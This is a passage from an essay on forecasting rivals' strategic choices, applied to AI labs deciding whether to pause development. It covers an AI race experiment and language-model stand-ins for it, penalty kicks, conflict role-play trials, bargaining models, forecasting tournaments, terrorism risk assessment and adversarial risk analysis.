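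Suppose A learns that B thinks A is 80% likely to pause. If B always chose its best response, A could be certain that B would pause. If decision-makers like B acted on their stated beliefs only 75% of the time, A should put the probability that B pauses at 75%, which is still high enough to make pausing worthwhile. If they did so only 60% of the time, A should continue. So even if A knows B's belief exactly, as Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem requires, A also needs to know how often rivals act on their beliefs.

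### An AI race with real players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, adapted a theoretical race game for people recruited online. Each of the 340 who finished played the part of a company racing one other company. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice:

- Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5.
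- Unsafe also paid more in the round itself. Against a Safe rival it paid 2.4 instead of 1, and against an Unsafe rival it paid 2 instead of 0.6.
- The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on there was a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company in front won a prize of 100, or the two split it if they were level.
- A company that won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The risk was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe.

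The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In a nine-round race, two companies that always choose Safe earn 59 each. Two that always choose Unsafe earn, on average, about 61 each if the maximum is 10%, 27 if it is 60%, and 7 if it is 90%. Even at 90%, a company has an incentive to choose Unsafe once if its rival always chooses Safe. That single round wins the whole prize with a 10% risk of a setback, for an expected payoff of 99.

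To see what theory predicts, Fernández Domingos and Han considered four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move after starting with either Safe or Unsafe. In their evolutionary model, strategies that earn more spread through a population. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, give the model's predictions at its main setting, and they differ greatly from what people did after the first round:

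| Maximum risk of a setback | Unsafe choices predicted | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.2% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 56.4% |

The predicted collapse between 60% and 90% didn't happen. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the hypothesis that people would play safer at 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. The predictions follow the Nash equilibria among the four strategies, so equilibrium reasoning also fails to predict people's choices here, at least in this reduced form of the game.

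A forecaster who ignored the payoffs and assumed that the 90% group would act like the 60% group would have been off by less than one percentage point, while the model was off by more than 54. Its confident prediction about the effect of a harsher penalty was wrong, even though models of incentives are supposed to be most useful for rules that nobody has tried, such as a new fine. The model fits better with a setting that gives payoffs much less influence on which strategies spread, but Fernández Domingos and Han chose that setting to match the data, and they chose the four strategies after seeing how people played.

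The other player's behavior seemed to matter more. The odds that someone would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. This figure came from an exploratory analysis. In the planned analysis, which allowed for differences between pairs in their general level of Unsafe play, the estimate for the rival's last move was less than half as large as in the comparable exploratory model and narrowly missed statistical significance. People may be responding to the whole course of the race more than to the latest move.

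The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often only after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, and this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. In a simpler version without these interaction terms, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. All the models left most of the variation between rounds unexplained. A forecaster might reasonably raise her estimate of the probability that a lab will cut corners after its rival has done so, but these results don't justify raising it much further if the lab has fallen behind.

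The experiment also provides little evidence about beliefs. Participants described what they had expected of their competitor in their own words, and only after the race, when they already knew what the competitor had done.

### Language models as stand-ins

Researchers could run thousands of these races at low cost by replacing people with language models, but only if the models chose as people do. Pham and colleagues gave the two-player race to seven models and compared their first five rounds with those of the human players. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

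GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54%, but different factors predicted its moves. When Pham and colleagues trained a separate program to predict each population's next move, the opponent's previous move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for humans and only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. A forecaster who chose this model because its average was close to the human one would be misled about how people respond to an opponent.

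Individual models were also much less varied than people. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. Human players appeared in all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, which is closer to the theoretical prediction for those two cases than the human players came. Such a model might be useful for working out what a payoff-driven player would do, but game theory can already be used for that.

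A model may make a plausible move without following the game. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Pham and colleagues didn't run that test on the seven models in the comparison, so we don't know whether those models have the same weakness.

The instructions affect the results even more than the choice of model does. When the prompt described a company's executive as highly risk-seeking instead of highly cautious, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, risk preference measured before the race had almost no relation to how they played. If a researcher asks a model to act as the head of a particular lab, its choices could therefore reflect little more than her own description of that person.

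### From participants to organisations

None of these experiments had a company or a government as a player. In the AI race, the bonus was at most £5, the task took about 20 minutes, and the players were anonymous. A lab's board has far more at stake and can spend weeks on a decision with expert advice. That might bring its choices closer to equilibrium, but equilibrium has described the choices of professional game theorists poorly, which is a reason for doubt. A board's decision may also be a compromise between people with different beliefs, so it may not be a best response to any single belief.

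Real labs can also talk to each other, make public promises and worry about their reputations, but players in the race could do none of this. A setback in the race hurt only the company that suffered it, unlike in the two-lab game, and the players knew their payoffs exactly. Forecasters of real conflicts sometimes use role-play to recreate more of the parties' situation, but participants still have to imagine the stakes.

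The numbers from these games therefore don't carry over to AI companies. The most transferable lesson is to avoid extreme forecasts. If the payoff from continuing alone is 5, the equilibrium forecast gives B a 0% chance of pausing. Forecasting 11% raises the Brier score (lower is better) by only 0.01 if B continues, and lowers it from 1 to 0.79 if B pauses. Over many such forecasts, 11% scores better than 0% if rivals pause more than about 5.5% of the time. Laboratory players depart from the predicted action much more often than that, though nobody has measured how often companies do.

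## Repeated play in the field and forecasts of real conflicts

Most people in laboratory experiments play an unfamiliar game for small sums. They might come closer to equilibrium if they had practised the game for years and the stakes were high. Economists have looked for such players outside the laboratory, and some of the best evidence comes from professional football.

### Penalty kicks

A penalty kick takes about 0.3 seconds to reach the goal, so the goalkeeper has to pick a side without seeing where the ball is going. The goalkeeper wants to match the kicker's choice and the kicker wants to avoid a match, as in the heads-or-tails game. The difference is that most kickers shoot better to one side, their natural side.

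Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals Play Minimax*, collected 1,417 penalties from 1995 to 2000, mostly from Spain, Italy and England. The share that ended in a goal depended on both choices. (He counted the few shots down the middle as shots to the natural side.)

| | Goalkeeper picks kicker's weaker side | Goalkeeper picks kicker's natural side |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker picks weaker side | 58.3% | 95.0% |
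| Kicker picks natural side | 92.9% | 69.9% |

In equilibrium, the goalkeeper picks the weaker side with a probability *g* that leaves the kicker indifferent:

58.3*g* + 95.0(1 − *g*) = 92.9*g* + 69.9(1 − *g*)

which makes *g* about 42%. The same calculation for the kicker gives about 39%. In fact goalkeepers picked the weaker side 42% of the time and kickers picked it 40% of the time.

Averages this close could still hide differences between individual players, so Palacios-Huerta tested the 42 players who had taken or faced at least 30 penalties. In equilibrium, a player should succeed equally often on both sides, since otherwise he should use the better side more. His choices should also follow no pattern that an opponent could exploit. Even if every player met both conditions, about two of the 42 would fail each test by chance at the usual 5% level. Three failed the first test and two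 failed the second.

A player can also pass because there is too little data to detect a departure from equilibrium. One kicker scored with 93% of his shots to the weaker side and 69% to the natural side, but 40 kicks weren't enough to rule out luck. Testing all the kickers together works better. Palacios-Huerta's simulations show that the joint test would have had a 70% chance of detecting it if goalkeepers had picked each side half the time, and a 95% chance if they had picked the natural side 70% of the time. So the data are good evidence against large departures from equilibrium and weaker evidence against small ones.

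Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose (2002), in *Testing Mixed-Strategy Equilibria When Players Are Heterogeneous*, had a smaller set of penalties, in which most players appeared five times or fewer. They therefore couldn't test individuals, but according to Palacios-Huerta the theory's main predictions about groups of players held up. Pooling players can mislead, because a kicker may rightly treat two goalkeepers differently. *Heterogeneity in Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, which follows pairs of players who met repeatedly, found most pairs consistent with the theory. Treating different opponents as identical produced false signs of inconsistency.

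This success gives a forecaster little advantage. The equilibrium probability of a kick to the natural side is 61%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.24, while a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Someone who ignored game theory and counted past kicks would forecast 60% and do just as well. She would also need less information, because the equilibrium calculation requires the scoring rate for every combination of choices.

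The calculation becomes more useful if the payoffs change, because we couldn't predict the players' new choices by counting old kicks. Suppose goalkeepers got better at saving shots to the kicker's natural side, so that when both players picked that side, kickers scored 60% of the time instead of 70%. In the new equilibrium, kickers would use their natural side only 53% of the time. Goalkeepers would also pick it less often, 50% of the time instead of 58%, even though they had improved there. But we can't tell from the match between theory and behaviour in a settled game how quickly players would find the new equilibrium.

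It is also unclear how far the skill transfers to other settings. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008), in *Experientia Docet*, had professional players and students play a laboratory game with the same formal structure as one that the professionals faced at work. The professionals played very close to equilibrium and the students didn't, though the economist John Wooders later reanalysed the data and disputed this. Even if the original finding holds, the professionals had spent years playing a game of that form, whereas no lab's board has had years of practice at deciding whether to pause.

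### New telephone companies

Companies sometimes face a similar choice many times. The US Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local telephone markets to competition, and new companies had to decide which cities to enter. Goldfarb and Xiao (2010), in *Who thinks about the competition?*, studied the decisions of 96 of these companies across 234 midsize cities in 1998.

Equilibrium alone may not predict which companies will enter a market. If a city has room for one newcomer and two companies are considering it, either one entering alone is an equilibrium. Goldfarb and Xiao therefore used the cognitive hierarchy model, in which each player expects rivals to think fewer steps ahead than she does. They assumed that a company at step 0 ignores its competitors, which is a more natural starting point for a business than choosing at random.

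Their estimate of the average number of steps was 2.59, above the 1.5 that Camerer and colleagues suggest for laboratory games. On that estimate, about 7% of companies ignored their rivals and another 19% assumed that all their rivals were doing so. Managers with more experience, or with a degree in economics or business, tended to avoid crowded markets. Companies with higher estimated ability were more likely to survive until 2002, and those that did had higher revenues.

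Many companies failed in 2001. In the 2002 data the estimate rose to 4.35, which suggests that the industry had moved towards equilibrium. Goldfarb and Xiao leave open whether the survivors had learned from experience or the companies that ignored their rivals had gone out of business. They also point out that by 2002 companies could see where their rivals already were, so avoiding a crowded city no longer took much foresight.

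The evidence is much less direct than for penalties. Nobody observed what the managers expected, and Goldfarb and Xiao have to assume that experience and education affected entry only by giving managers a better sense of what competitors would do. Experienced managers might instead have had inside information about their rivals' plans. The model also doesn't allow a direct statistical test against Nash equilibrium, so there are no figures comparable to the 70% and 95% from the penalty simulations.

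Still, the early crowding is striking, because laboratory players deciding whether to enter a market come close to the equilibrium number of entrants on their first attempt. Those players know how many entrants the market has room for, whereas the telephone companies had to guess and, according to one history that Goldfarb and Xiao quote, probably "did not count on each other's dividing the take". Practice may matter too, since Goldfarb and Xiao cite work by Ali Hortaçsu and Steven Puller on electricity auctions, in which older and more experienced firms bid closer to equilibrium than others did.

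AI labs deciding whether to pause look more like the telephone companies of 1998 than those of 2002, because they have had few similar decisions to learn from and competition hasn't yet removed the labs that misjudge their rivals.

### Eight disguised conflicts

In the 1990s, New Zealand's government began to break up its monopoly electricity generator. Contact Energy, one of the resulting companies, had its executives play the managers of the competing generators in trading simulations. The behaviour in these role-plays was so unlike what the executives expected that they ignored the results. A manager at Contact later told Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, that the role-plays had been right and that game theory had been no help at all.

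Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, compared three ways of forecasting decisions in six real conflicts that people were unlikely to recognise. He described the conflicts to 21 game theorists and asked them to choose the most likely decision in each from a short list. Other participants chose from the same lists using their unaided judgement. A third group acted out the conflicts in the roles of the people involved, and the decisions they reached counted as their forecasts. The role-players were right 64% of the time, the game theorists 37% and the unaided judges 28%.

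In one of the six conflicts, the parties didn't interact. Without that conflict, the game theorists' share of correct forecasts fell to 28%, compared with 27% for unaided judgement and 61% for role-play. Commentators, including the game theorists Ido Erev and Alvin Roth, suggested that game theory might suit some kinds of conflict better than others.

Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, took up the suggestion. He looked at which conflicts game theorists had chosen for their own forecasting studies and added three cases of similar kinds. One was an employee's grievance over her pay grade, another a hostile takeover bid for a telephone company, and the third a dispute in 1975 in which Iraq and Syria came close to war over the water of the Euphrates. These are the combined results, as percentages of correct forecasts:

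| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest over public funding | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Pay plan for football players | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment dispute between managers | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee's grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
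| Euphrates water dispute | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play did best in all eight conflicts. If it were no better than game theory, the chance of it beating game theory in all eight would be 1 in 256. Few people expect this result. When Green and his colleague Scott Armstrong asked 77 academics, students and practitioners beforehand how accurate the forecasts would be, the median guess was 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-players.

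The finding that game theorists were about as accurate as unaided judgement is much less secure. The game theorists did better in five conflicts and worse in three. None of their seven forecasts of the takeover was right. Without that case, their average rises to 35%, while unaided judgement stays at 31%. Eight conflicts are too few to rule out a modest advantage for the game theorists.

Green checked several other ways the trial might have been unfair. Role-play reduced errors by about as much in the four cases that game theorists found easiest (49%) as in the four they found hardest (45%), which suggests that its advantage didn't depend on choosing cases that were unusually hard for them. Experience didn't help, as game theorists with less than five years of it were right 38% of the time and the others 29%. Those who spent at least 40 minutes on a forecast did slightly worse than those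 who spent less, but this is hard to interpret because people may spend longer on cases they find confusing.

Armstrong's *Assessing Game Theory* (2002) argued that the biases in the first trial favoured the game theorists. He was not neutral, since three of the conflicts came from his own earlier research on role-play. Green's *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002) answered the other commentators and maintained that forecasters should prefer role-play. Independent researchers testing their own set of conflicts would provide better evidence than either of them can.

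A more basic limitation is that Green defined game theory as whatever game theorists do when given a practical forecasting problem. They didn't have to write down payoffs or solve for an equilibrium, and about four-fifths of their forecasts took less than an hour. The trials therefore test how well game theorists judge unfamiliar conflicts from a short description, not how well a carefully built model would do. That kind of judgment may be more relevant to someone forecasting what an AI lab will do, because she doesn't know the payoffs either.

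Role-play may work because it avoids Myerson's regress, since nobody has to calculate what B expects A to expect. The person playing A makes an offer, the person playing B reacts, and the misunderstandings and irritation of a real dispute can develop. Repeating the role-play also gives the forecaster a probability. If she runs the two-lab game ten times and B pauses in four, her estimate is 40%, but with so few trials the true rate in such role-plays could easily be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. That range includes the 2/3 at which A should change its mind, so she would need many more role-plays. All of them could still be wrong in the same way, just as most groups were wrong about the artists' protest.

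Past cases can also improve a direct judgement. In Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, conflict experts using unaided judgement did no better than chance. Experts who worked systematically from similar past conflicts did better than chance, though not as well as student role-players. So Kadane and Larkey's advice to use all the evidence about how others behave seems sound, but people don't follow it well without some structure.

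### Bueno de Mesquita's bargaining model

Green wrote to the 474 addresses he had used to recruit game theorists for his first trial. He included a link to a draft of his paper and asked for evidence that game theory predicts real conflicts. He received eighteen replies, none of which contained substantive evidence. Steven Brams, who had applied game theory to Northern Ireland, wrote that his predictions had "for the most part been borne out by events".

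The boldest claims of this kind concern a model by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita. Experts on a political issue first list everyone who can influence the decision. For each actor, they estimate a position on a numerical scale, the power to affect the result, and the issue's salience, which is how much the actor cares about it compared with other matters. Power multiplied by salience gives the actor's weight in the decision.

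Suppose a government is deciding how many months a compulsory pause in AI training should last:

| Actor | Preferred pause | Power | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs | 0 months | 60 | 0.9 | 54 |
| Regulator | 6 months | 50 | 0.6 | 30 |
| Legislature | 12 months | 100 | 0.2 | 20 |

The weighted average is about 4 months. The weighted median, the position with no more than half the total weight on either side, is 0, because the labs hold 54 of the 104 points. If the experts had put the labs' salience at 0.8 instead of 0.9, the labs would hold 48 of 98 points and the median would rise to 6 months, while the average would barely change.

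Bueno de Mesquita's model uses numbers like these to simulate bargaining. Each actor compares what it could gain by challenging another with what it could lose, and weaker actors concede to stronger ones. The process repeats until further rounds would change little. The model is a compromise between the two views in the 1982 dispute because its inputs are experts' direct judgements and its output comes from strategic reasoning.

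The best-known accuracy figure for Bueno de Mesquita's forecasting model, about 90%, comes from Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst who worked with an early version. Outsiders can't rescore the CIA's full set of forecasts, so they can't tell how precise the forecasts were or how many predicted that little would change. The program behind Bueno de Mesquita's consulting work is proprietary, and researchers had to reconstruct the older model from scattered descriptions to examine it.

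Academics have tested models of this kind on European Union legislation, where researchers can check both the experts' estimates and the outcomes. In *The European Union Decides* (2006), Robert Thomson and colleagues found that simple compromise, which is close to the weighted average above, predicted better than more elaborate bargaining models. If that holds more widely, most of the model's accuracy comes from asking well-informed people what each actor wants and how strongly, and little comes from the game theory.

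### Forecasting tournaments

Tournament forecasters state probabilities directly, without using a model. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a contest in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events, including many government decisions. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the contest and found that brief training in probability and working in teams both improved accuracy. The best forecasters, called superforecasters, mostly stayed accurate in later years, so their earlier success wasn't just luck.

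None of these forecasters had to show that their probabilities fitted an equilibrium. This supports the decision-analytic view as a practical method, though the contest had no rival team that derived its forecasts from equilibrium models. Many superforecasters probably thought about governments' incentives before they chose a number.

Many tournaments calculate Brier scores by adding the squared errors for both "yes" and "no", which doubles the score, so a forecast of 50% gets 0.5 instead of 0.25. Easy questions also lower the score. If governments take the step in question by the deadline in only 10% of cases, someone who always answers 10% will score 0.09 on the scale used here without knowing anything about any of the governments. Average scores usually combine questions about governments' choices with others about elections or prices, so they don't show how well anyone predicts those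 choices.

ForecastBench, a regularly updated test that began in 2024, compares language models with human forecasters on the same kind of question. In its first results, superforecasters outperformed the best models of the time. AI systems have improved so much since then that this ranking is a poor guide to how the two compare today.

Equilibrium predictions are accurate when the players get quick feedback on the same game, as goalkeepers do. Direct forecasts improve when the forecaster gets feedback, which can come from decisions by many different governments, even if none of them ever faces the same choice again. A forecaster of AI labs can therefore practise on smaller questions, such as whether a lab will meet a promised release date, long before the labs have had any practice at pausing.

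She will have to list the possible answers herself, which Green and the tournaments do for their participants. Green's participants chose among a handful of decisions that included the real one. Anthropic's delay, with smaller-scale research continuing, was neither Pause nor Continue. A forecaster who had considered only those two options could have carefully assigned each a probability and still missed what happened.

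## Risk analysis of intelligent opponents

In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tried to assess the risk of bioterrorism by listing an opponent's options at every step and giving each one a probability. A presidential directive had called for regular assessments to guide spending on defence. DHS borrowed its method from nuclear safety, where engineers estimate how often pumps and valves fail. Unlike pumps and valves, terrorists can study a country's defences before they choose a target, and critics argued that a fixed probability can't describe such a choice.

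### Seventeen steps to an attack

DHS used an event tree, a diagram that starts from one event and branches at each step into the possible next outcomes. The tree had 17 stages, according to *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006* (2008), a review DHS requested from the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. The stages included how often a group tries to attack, which of eight kinds of target it picks, which of 28 biological agents it uses, how it makes and transports the agent, and whether the authorities intercept it. Experts supplied the branch probabilities, which could depend on the branches taken earlier.

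DHS calculated the probability of a complete scenario by multiplying the probabilities along its path. Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a group will choose an outdoor target, a 10% chance that it will then choose anthrax, and a 50% chance that it will avoid capture. The scenario then has a probability of 1%. If it would kill 10,000 people, it adds 100 expected deaths to the risk from anthrax. DHS added up the risks from each agent's scenarios and ranked the agents by their totals. The largest tree for a single agent had 192,928 scenarios.

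Some of the faults the National Research Council found were mathematical. If a group that has carried out one attack has a 90% chance of succeeding at each further attack until someone stops it, it will carry out 10 attacks on average, including the first. DHS's formula gave 1.25, and a later version gave 91. DHS also scaled its results so that the risks of all the agents added to 1. If a new alarm system cut the expected deaths from every agent by two-thirds, the scaled figures would not change.

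The experts had also given a range of values for each probability, but this was wasted effort because only the average affects the expected number of deaths. An expert who thinks the chance of an attack is equally likely to be 20% or 60% should expect as many deaths as one who is sure it is 40%. The range would matter only if the experts planned to update their probabilities, as the labs do when they learn from each other's choices.

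DHS could have corrected these faults without changing its method, but the National Research Council's main objection was to the method itself, which treated terrorists' decisions as random events. The council argued that in a problem this complex, analysts should work out the probability of each decision from what the terrorists want and can see, making it "an output of analysis, not an input". Under DHS's method, if scientists discovered that an agent was far deadlier than previously thought, the estimated deaths would change, but the probability that terrorists would choose that agent would not. The council advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had dealt with its faults.

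Five members of the review committee added an analogy with the attacks of 11 September 2001 in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They argue that experts would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center as its target and planes as its weapon, and that multiplying these by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. This argument is weaker than the council's. Any one detailed scenario is improbable, and an event tree allows for that by adding up all the scenarios. The total would have been too low only if the experts had left out important scenarios or underestimated their probabilities.

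### When the attacker can switch targets

Suppose a terrorist can attack an airport or a port. An attack would kill 100 people at the airport or 80 at the port, and defending either one would cut the deaths there to 40. Experts think he is 80% likely to attack the airport and 20% likely to attack the port. But he can see the defences, and if only one target is defended, he attacks the other.

| Defence | Expected deaths with fixed probabilities | Expected deaths if he switches |
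|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 96 |
| Airport only | 48 | 80 |
| Port only | 88 | 100 |
| Both | 40 | 40 |

Fixed probabilities can make a defence look much better or much worse than it is. Defending the airport saves 16 lives, but fixed probabilities give an estimate of 48. Once the airport is defended, defending the port saves 40 more lives, rather than the estimated 8. Defending only the port makes things slightly worse, because it sends every attack to the airport.

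Economists know this problem as the Lucas critique. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that a statistical model fitted to people's behaviour under one economic policy can't reliably predict the effects of another, because people's behaviour depends on what they expect the government to do. For example, employment may have risen in the past when inflation was unexpectedly high, but a government can't keep employment high by planning more inflation, because firms and workers will come to expect it.

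The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox applied similar reasoning to terrorism in *Game Theory and Risk Analysis* (2009). He thought that game theorists needed risk analysts to estimate the consequences of each pair of choices, and that risk analysts needed to treat an attack as a decision instead of asking the defender's experts how likely it is.

Two years later Cox and Gerald Brown, who had served on the council's committee, pointed out in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) that terrorists can research different attacks before choosing one. Suppose exactly one of two buildings has a broken alarm, and an attack succeeds only there. Analysts who don't know which building it is might give each a 50% chance of being attacked and a 50% chance of having the broken alarm. If they multiply these for each building and add the results, they get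 a 50% chance of a successful attack. But if the attacker has found out which alarm is broken, he will choose that building, and the chance of success is 100%.

Each of the analysts' probabilities is reasonable, but the analysts mistakenly treat them as independent. In a reply to critics, Brown and Cox went further, saying that asking intelligence analysts to allow for what terrorists know may be "worse than useless" when the attacker knows things the analysts don't. That seems too strong for this example. Analysts who suspect that the attacker knows about the alarm can put his chance of success at 100% without knowing which building he will choose. They would misjudge his chance only if it didn't occur to them that he might know about the alarm.

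Lab A could make the same mistake about lab B. Suppose B continues mainly when secret tests show that its new model is very strong. A pause by A alone would then do the most harm in exactly the cases where B continues, so A would underestimate the risk of pausing if it used the average harm.

### Making the probability depend on the policy

DHS (2008) defended its approach in a response with an attached note by Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who argued that analysts can estimate the probability of an attack given the current defences and re-estimate it when the defences change. For example, they expected equipment that protects airliners from shoulder-fired missiles to deter many terrorists from using such missiles at all.

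They also polled seven experts. Five agreed that probabilistic risk analysis and event trees are useful tools for studying terrorism, and the other two wanted to supplement them with other methods. The poll is little evidence about the 2006 assessment, because the experts weren't necessarily familiar with it. But the council had recommended new models "in addition to using event trees", so the two sides were closer than the tone of the dispute suggests.

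The reply about conditional probabilities is sound. In the example, the experts only need to say that an attack on the airport is 80% likely if neither target is defended and 0% likely if only the airport is defended. These estimates can be direct beliefs of the kind Kadane and Larkey defended. The policy-response argument is therefore an objection to fixed probabilities, but not to subjective ones. However, DHS's experts hadn't estimated how terrorists would respond to each possible defence.

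Experts would have to make many judgements to estimate directly how likely each attack is given the defences in place. Ten possible defences, each either present or absent, give 1,024 combinations, and an expert would need a separate set of probabilities for each. Records of past attacks may not help much either. If governments mostly defend the targets that terrorists already favour, well-defended targets could have more attacks than others even though the defences work. A model of the attacker's decision can produce all the conditional probabilities from one set of judgements about what he wants and knows.

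The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* suggests three such models. In the first, which keeps DHS's tree, the terrorist chooses whichever branch maximises the expected damage. In the second, the defender invests, the terrorist responds and the defender then limits the damage. The third uses game theory. The council also recommended red teaming, in which people play the terrorists, much as in Green's role-plays. It noted that red teaming reveals weaknesses but doesn't directly show how to divide a budget between defences.

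In the first two models, the terrorist always does the most damage he can. The National Research Council said that this approach does not require predicting what terrorists will do and gives a cautious estimate of the risk. Assuming the worst may be sensible for designing defences, but it is a poor way to forecast what an AI lab will do, because Lab B wants to do well for itself, and in the original game it does best when A does well too.

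### Modelling the opponent's decision

Howard Raiffa, one of the founders of decision analysis, proposed an asymmetric approach in which the analyst advises one side on what it should do, based on probabilities for what the other side will do (Rios, Rios Insua and Banks, 2009, *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*). The analyst doesn't have to assume that the opponent is rational or find an equilibrium between the two sides' actions.

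Raiffa's approach leaves open where the description comes from. Adversarial risk analysis tries to fill this gap. According to Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, Kadane and Larkey and Raiffa had started the Bayesian approach to games without giving a procedure for working out the probabilities. The procedure for lab A has five steps:

1. Write down B's decision as B would see it, including its options and what it gets from each.
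2. Put probability distributions on whatever A doesn't know, such as B's payoffs and B's belief about A.
3. Find B's best choice for each combination of payoffs and belief.
4. Add up the probabilities of the combinations in which B pauses.
5. Use the total as A's belief about B, and choose A's best response.

Suppose A knows every payoff in the table except *x*, what B would get by continuing alone. A thinks *x* is 2 with probability 0.3, 3 with probability 0.4, and 5 with probability 0.3. A also doesn't know *q*, the probability B assigns to A pausing, and treats it as uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, whatever *x* is.

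B gets 4*q* on average from pausing and *xq* + 2(1 − *q*) from continuing. It therefore pauses if

(6 − *x*)*q* > 2

The threshold for *q* is 1/2 if *x* is 2, and 2/3 if *x* is 3. If *x* is 5, *q* would have to be above 2, which is impossible.

| B's payoff from continuing alone | Probability of this payoff | B pauses if *q* is above | Probability that *q* is high enough | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
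| 2 | 0.3 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 2/3 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.3 | never | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.28, so A's probability that B will pause is 28%. This is well below 2/3, so A should continue.

Most real problems have too many combinations to work out by hand. An analyst can have a computer draw payoffs and beliefs at random from her distributions, find the opponent's best choice each time, and count how often he chooses each action. *Insider threat modeling* (Joshi, Rios and Rios, 2019) sets out this method for an organisation that wants to protect itself from its own staff. With 1,000 draws, the estimate for the two labs would usually be within about 3 percentage points of 28%.

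Now suppose a treaty imposes a penalty of 3 on any lab that uses its rival's pause to gain a very large lead, and inspectors can verify whether a lab has done so. A payoff of 5 becomes 2, while smaller leads go unpunished. B's payoff is now 2 with probability 0.6 and 3 with probability 0.4. The calculation becomes

0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/3 = 0.43

The treaty might also make B more confident in A, since A faces the same inspectors. Suppose *q* is now equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 1, a range of 0.6. The part of that range above 1/2 is 0.5 long, so a B with a payoff of 2 pauses with probability 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. The part above 2/3 is 1/3 long, so a B with a payoff of 3 pauses with probability 0.33/0.6, or 0.56. The total is

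0.6 × 0.83 + 0.4 × 0.56 = 0.72

A's own payoffs haven't changed, because it would get only 3 by continuing alone.

| | Probability that B pauses | A's expected payoff from pausing | A's expected payoff from continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.28 | 1.13 | 2.28 |
| Penalty | 0.43 | 1.73 | 2.43 |
| Penalty and a more confident B | 0.72 | 2.89 | 2.72 |

A should pause only in the last case. If A had kept to its original 28%, it would have continued in all three. Neither the penalty nor the extra confidence is enough by itself to justify pausing. Without the penalty, the extra confidence would raise the probability only to 47%.

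The change in B's confidence has a larger effect than the penalty, but the model does not determine the size of that change, so A has to judge how far inspections would reassure B. With the penalty in place, A pauses only if the bottom of the range for *q* is above 0.35. The assumed bottom of 0.4 is only slightly higher, so A should look hard for evidence of what B's leaders think before relying on this result.

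### Bayesian games

Harsanyi's Bayesian games also allow for uncertainty about payoffs. Each player has a type, which it knows and the others don't, and the players share a prior over the types. In the two-lab game, B's type would be its payoff of 2, 3 or 5. Both labs would have to know the probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, know that the other knows them, and so on. A Bayes-Nash equilibrium gives every type of every player a plan that is a best response to the other players' plans.

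A's distribution for *q* now drops out, because B's belief must match what A actually does. Without the penalty, this leaves three equilibria:

- If A continues for certain, every type of B continues, and A does best to continue.
- If A pauses for certain, B pauses unless its payoff is 5. The probability that B pauses is therefore 0.7, just high enough for A to pause.
- If A pauses with probability 2/3, a B with a payoff of 3 is indifferent. If it pauses 11 times out of 12, the total probability that B pauses is 2/3, which makes A indifferent too.

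The probability that B pauses is 0, 0.7 or 2/3, depending on the equilibrium, compared with 0.28 in the adversarial risk analysis. The penalty raises the 0.7 to 1 and leaves the other two unchanged. Harsanyi's method keeps the beliefs consistent, but A must still decide which equilibrium to expect. Adversarial risk analysis gives A a single probability, which depends on the distribution A had to supply for B's belief.

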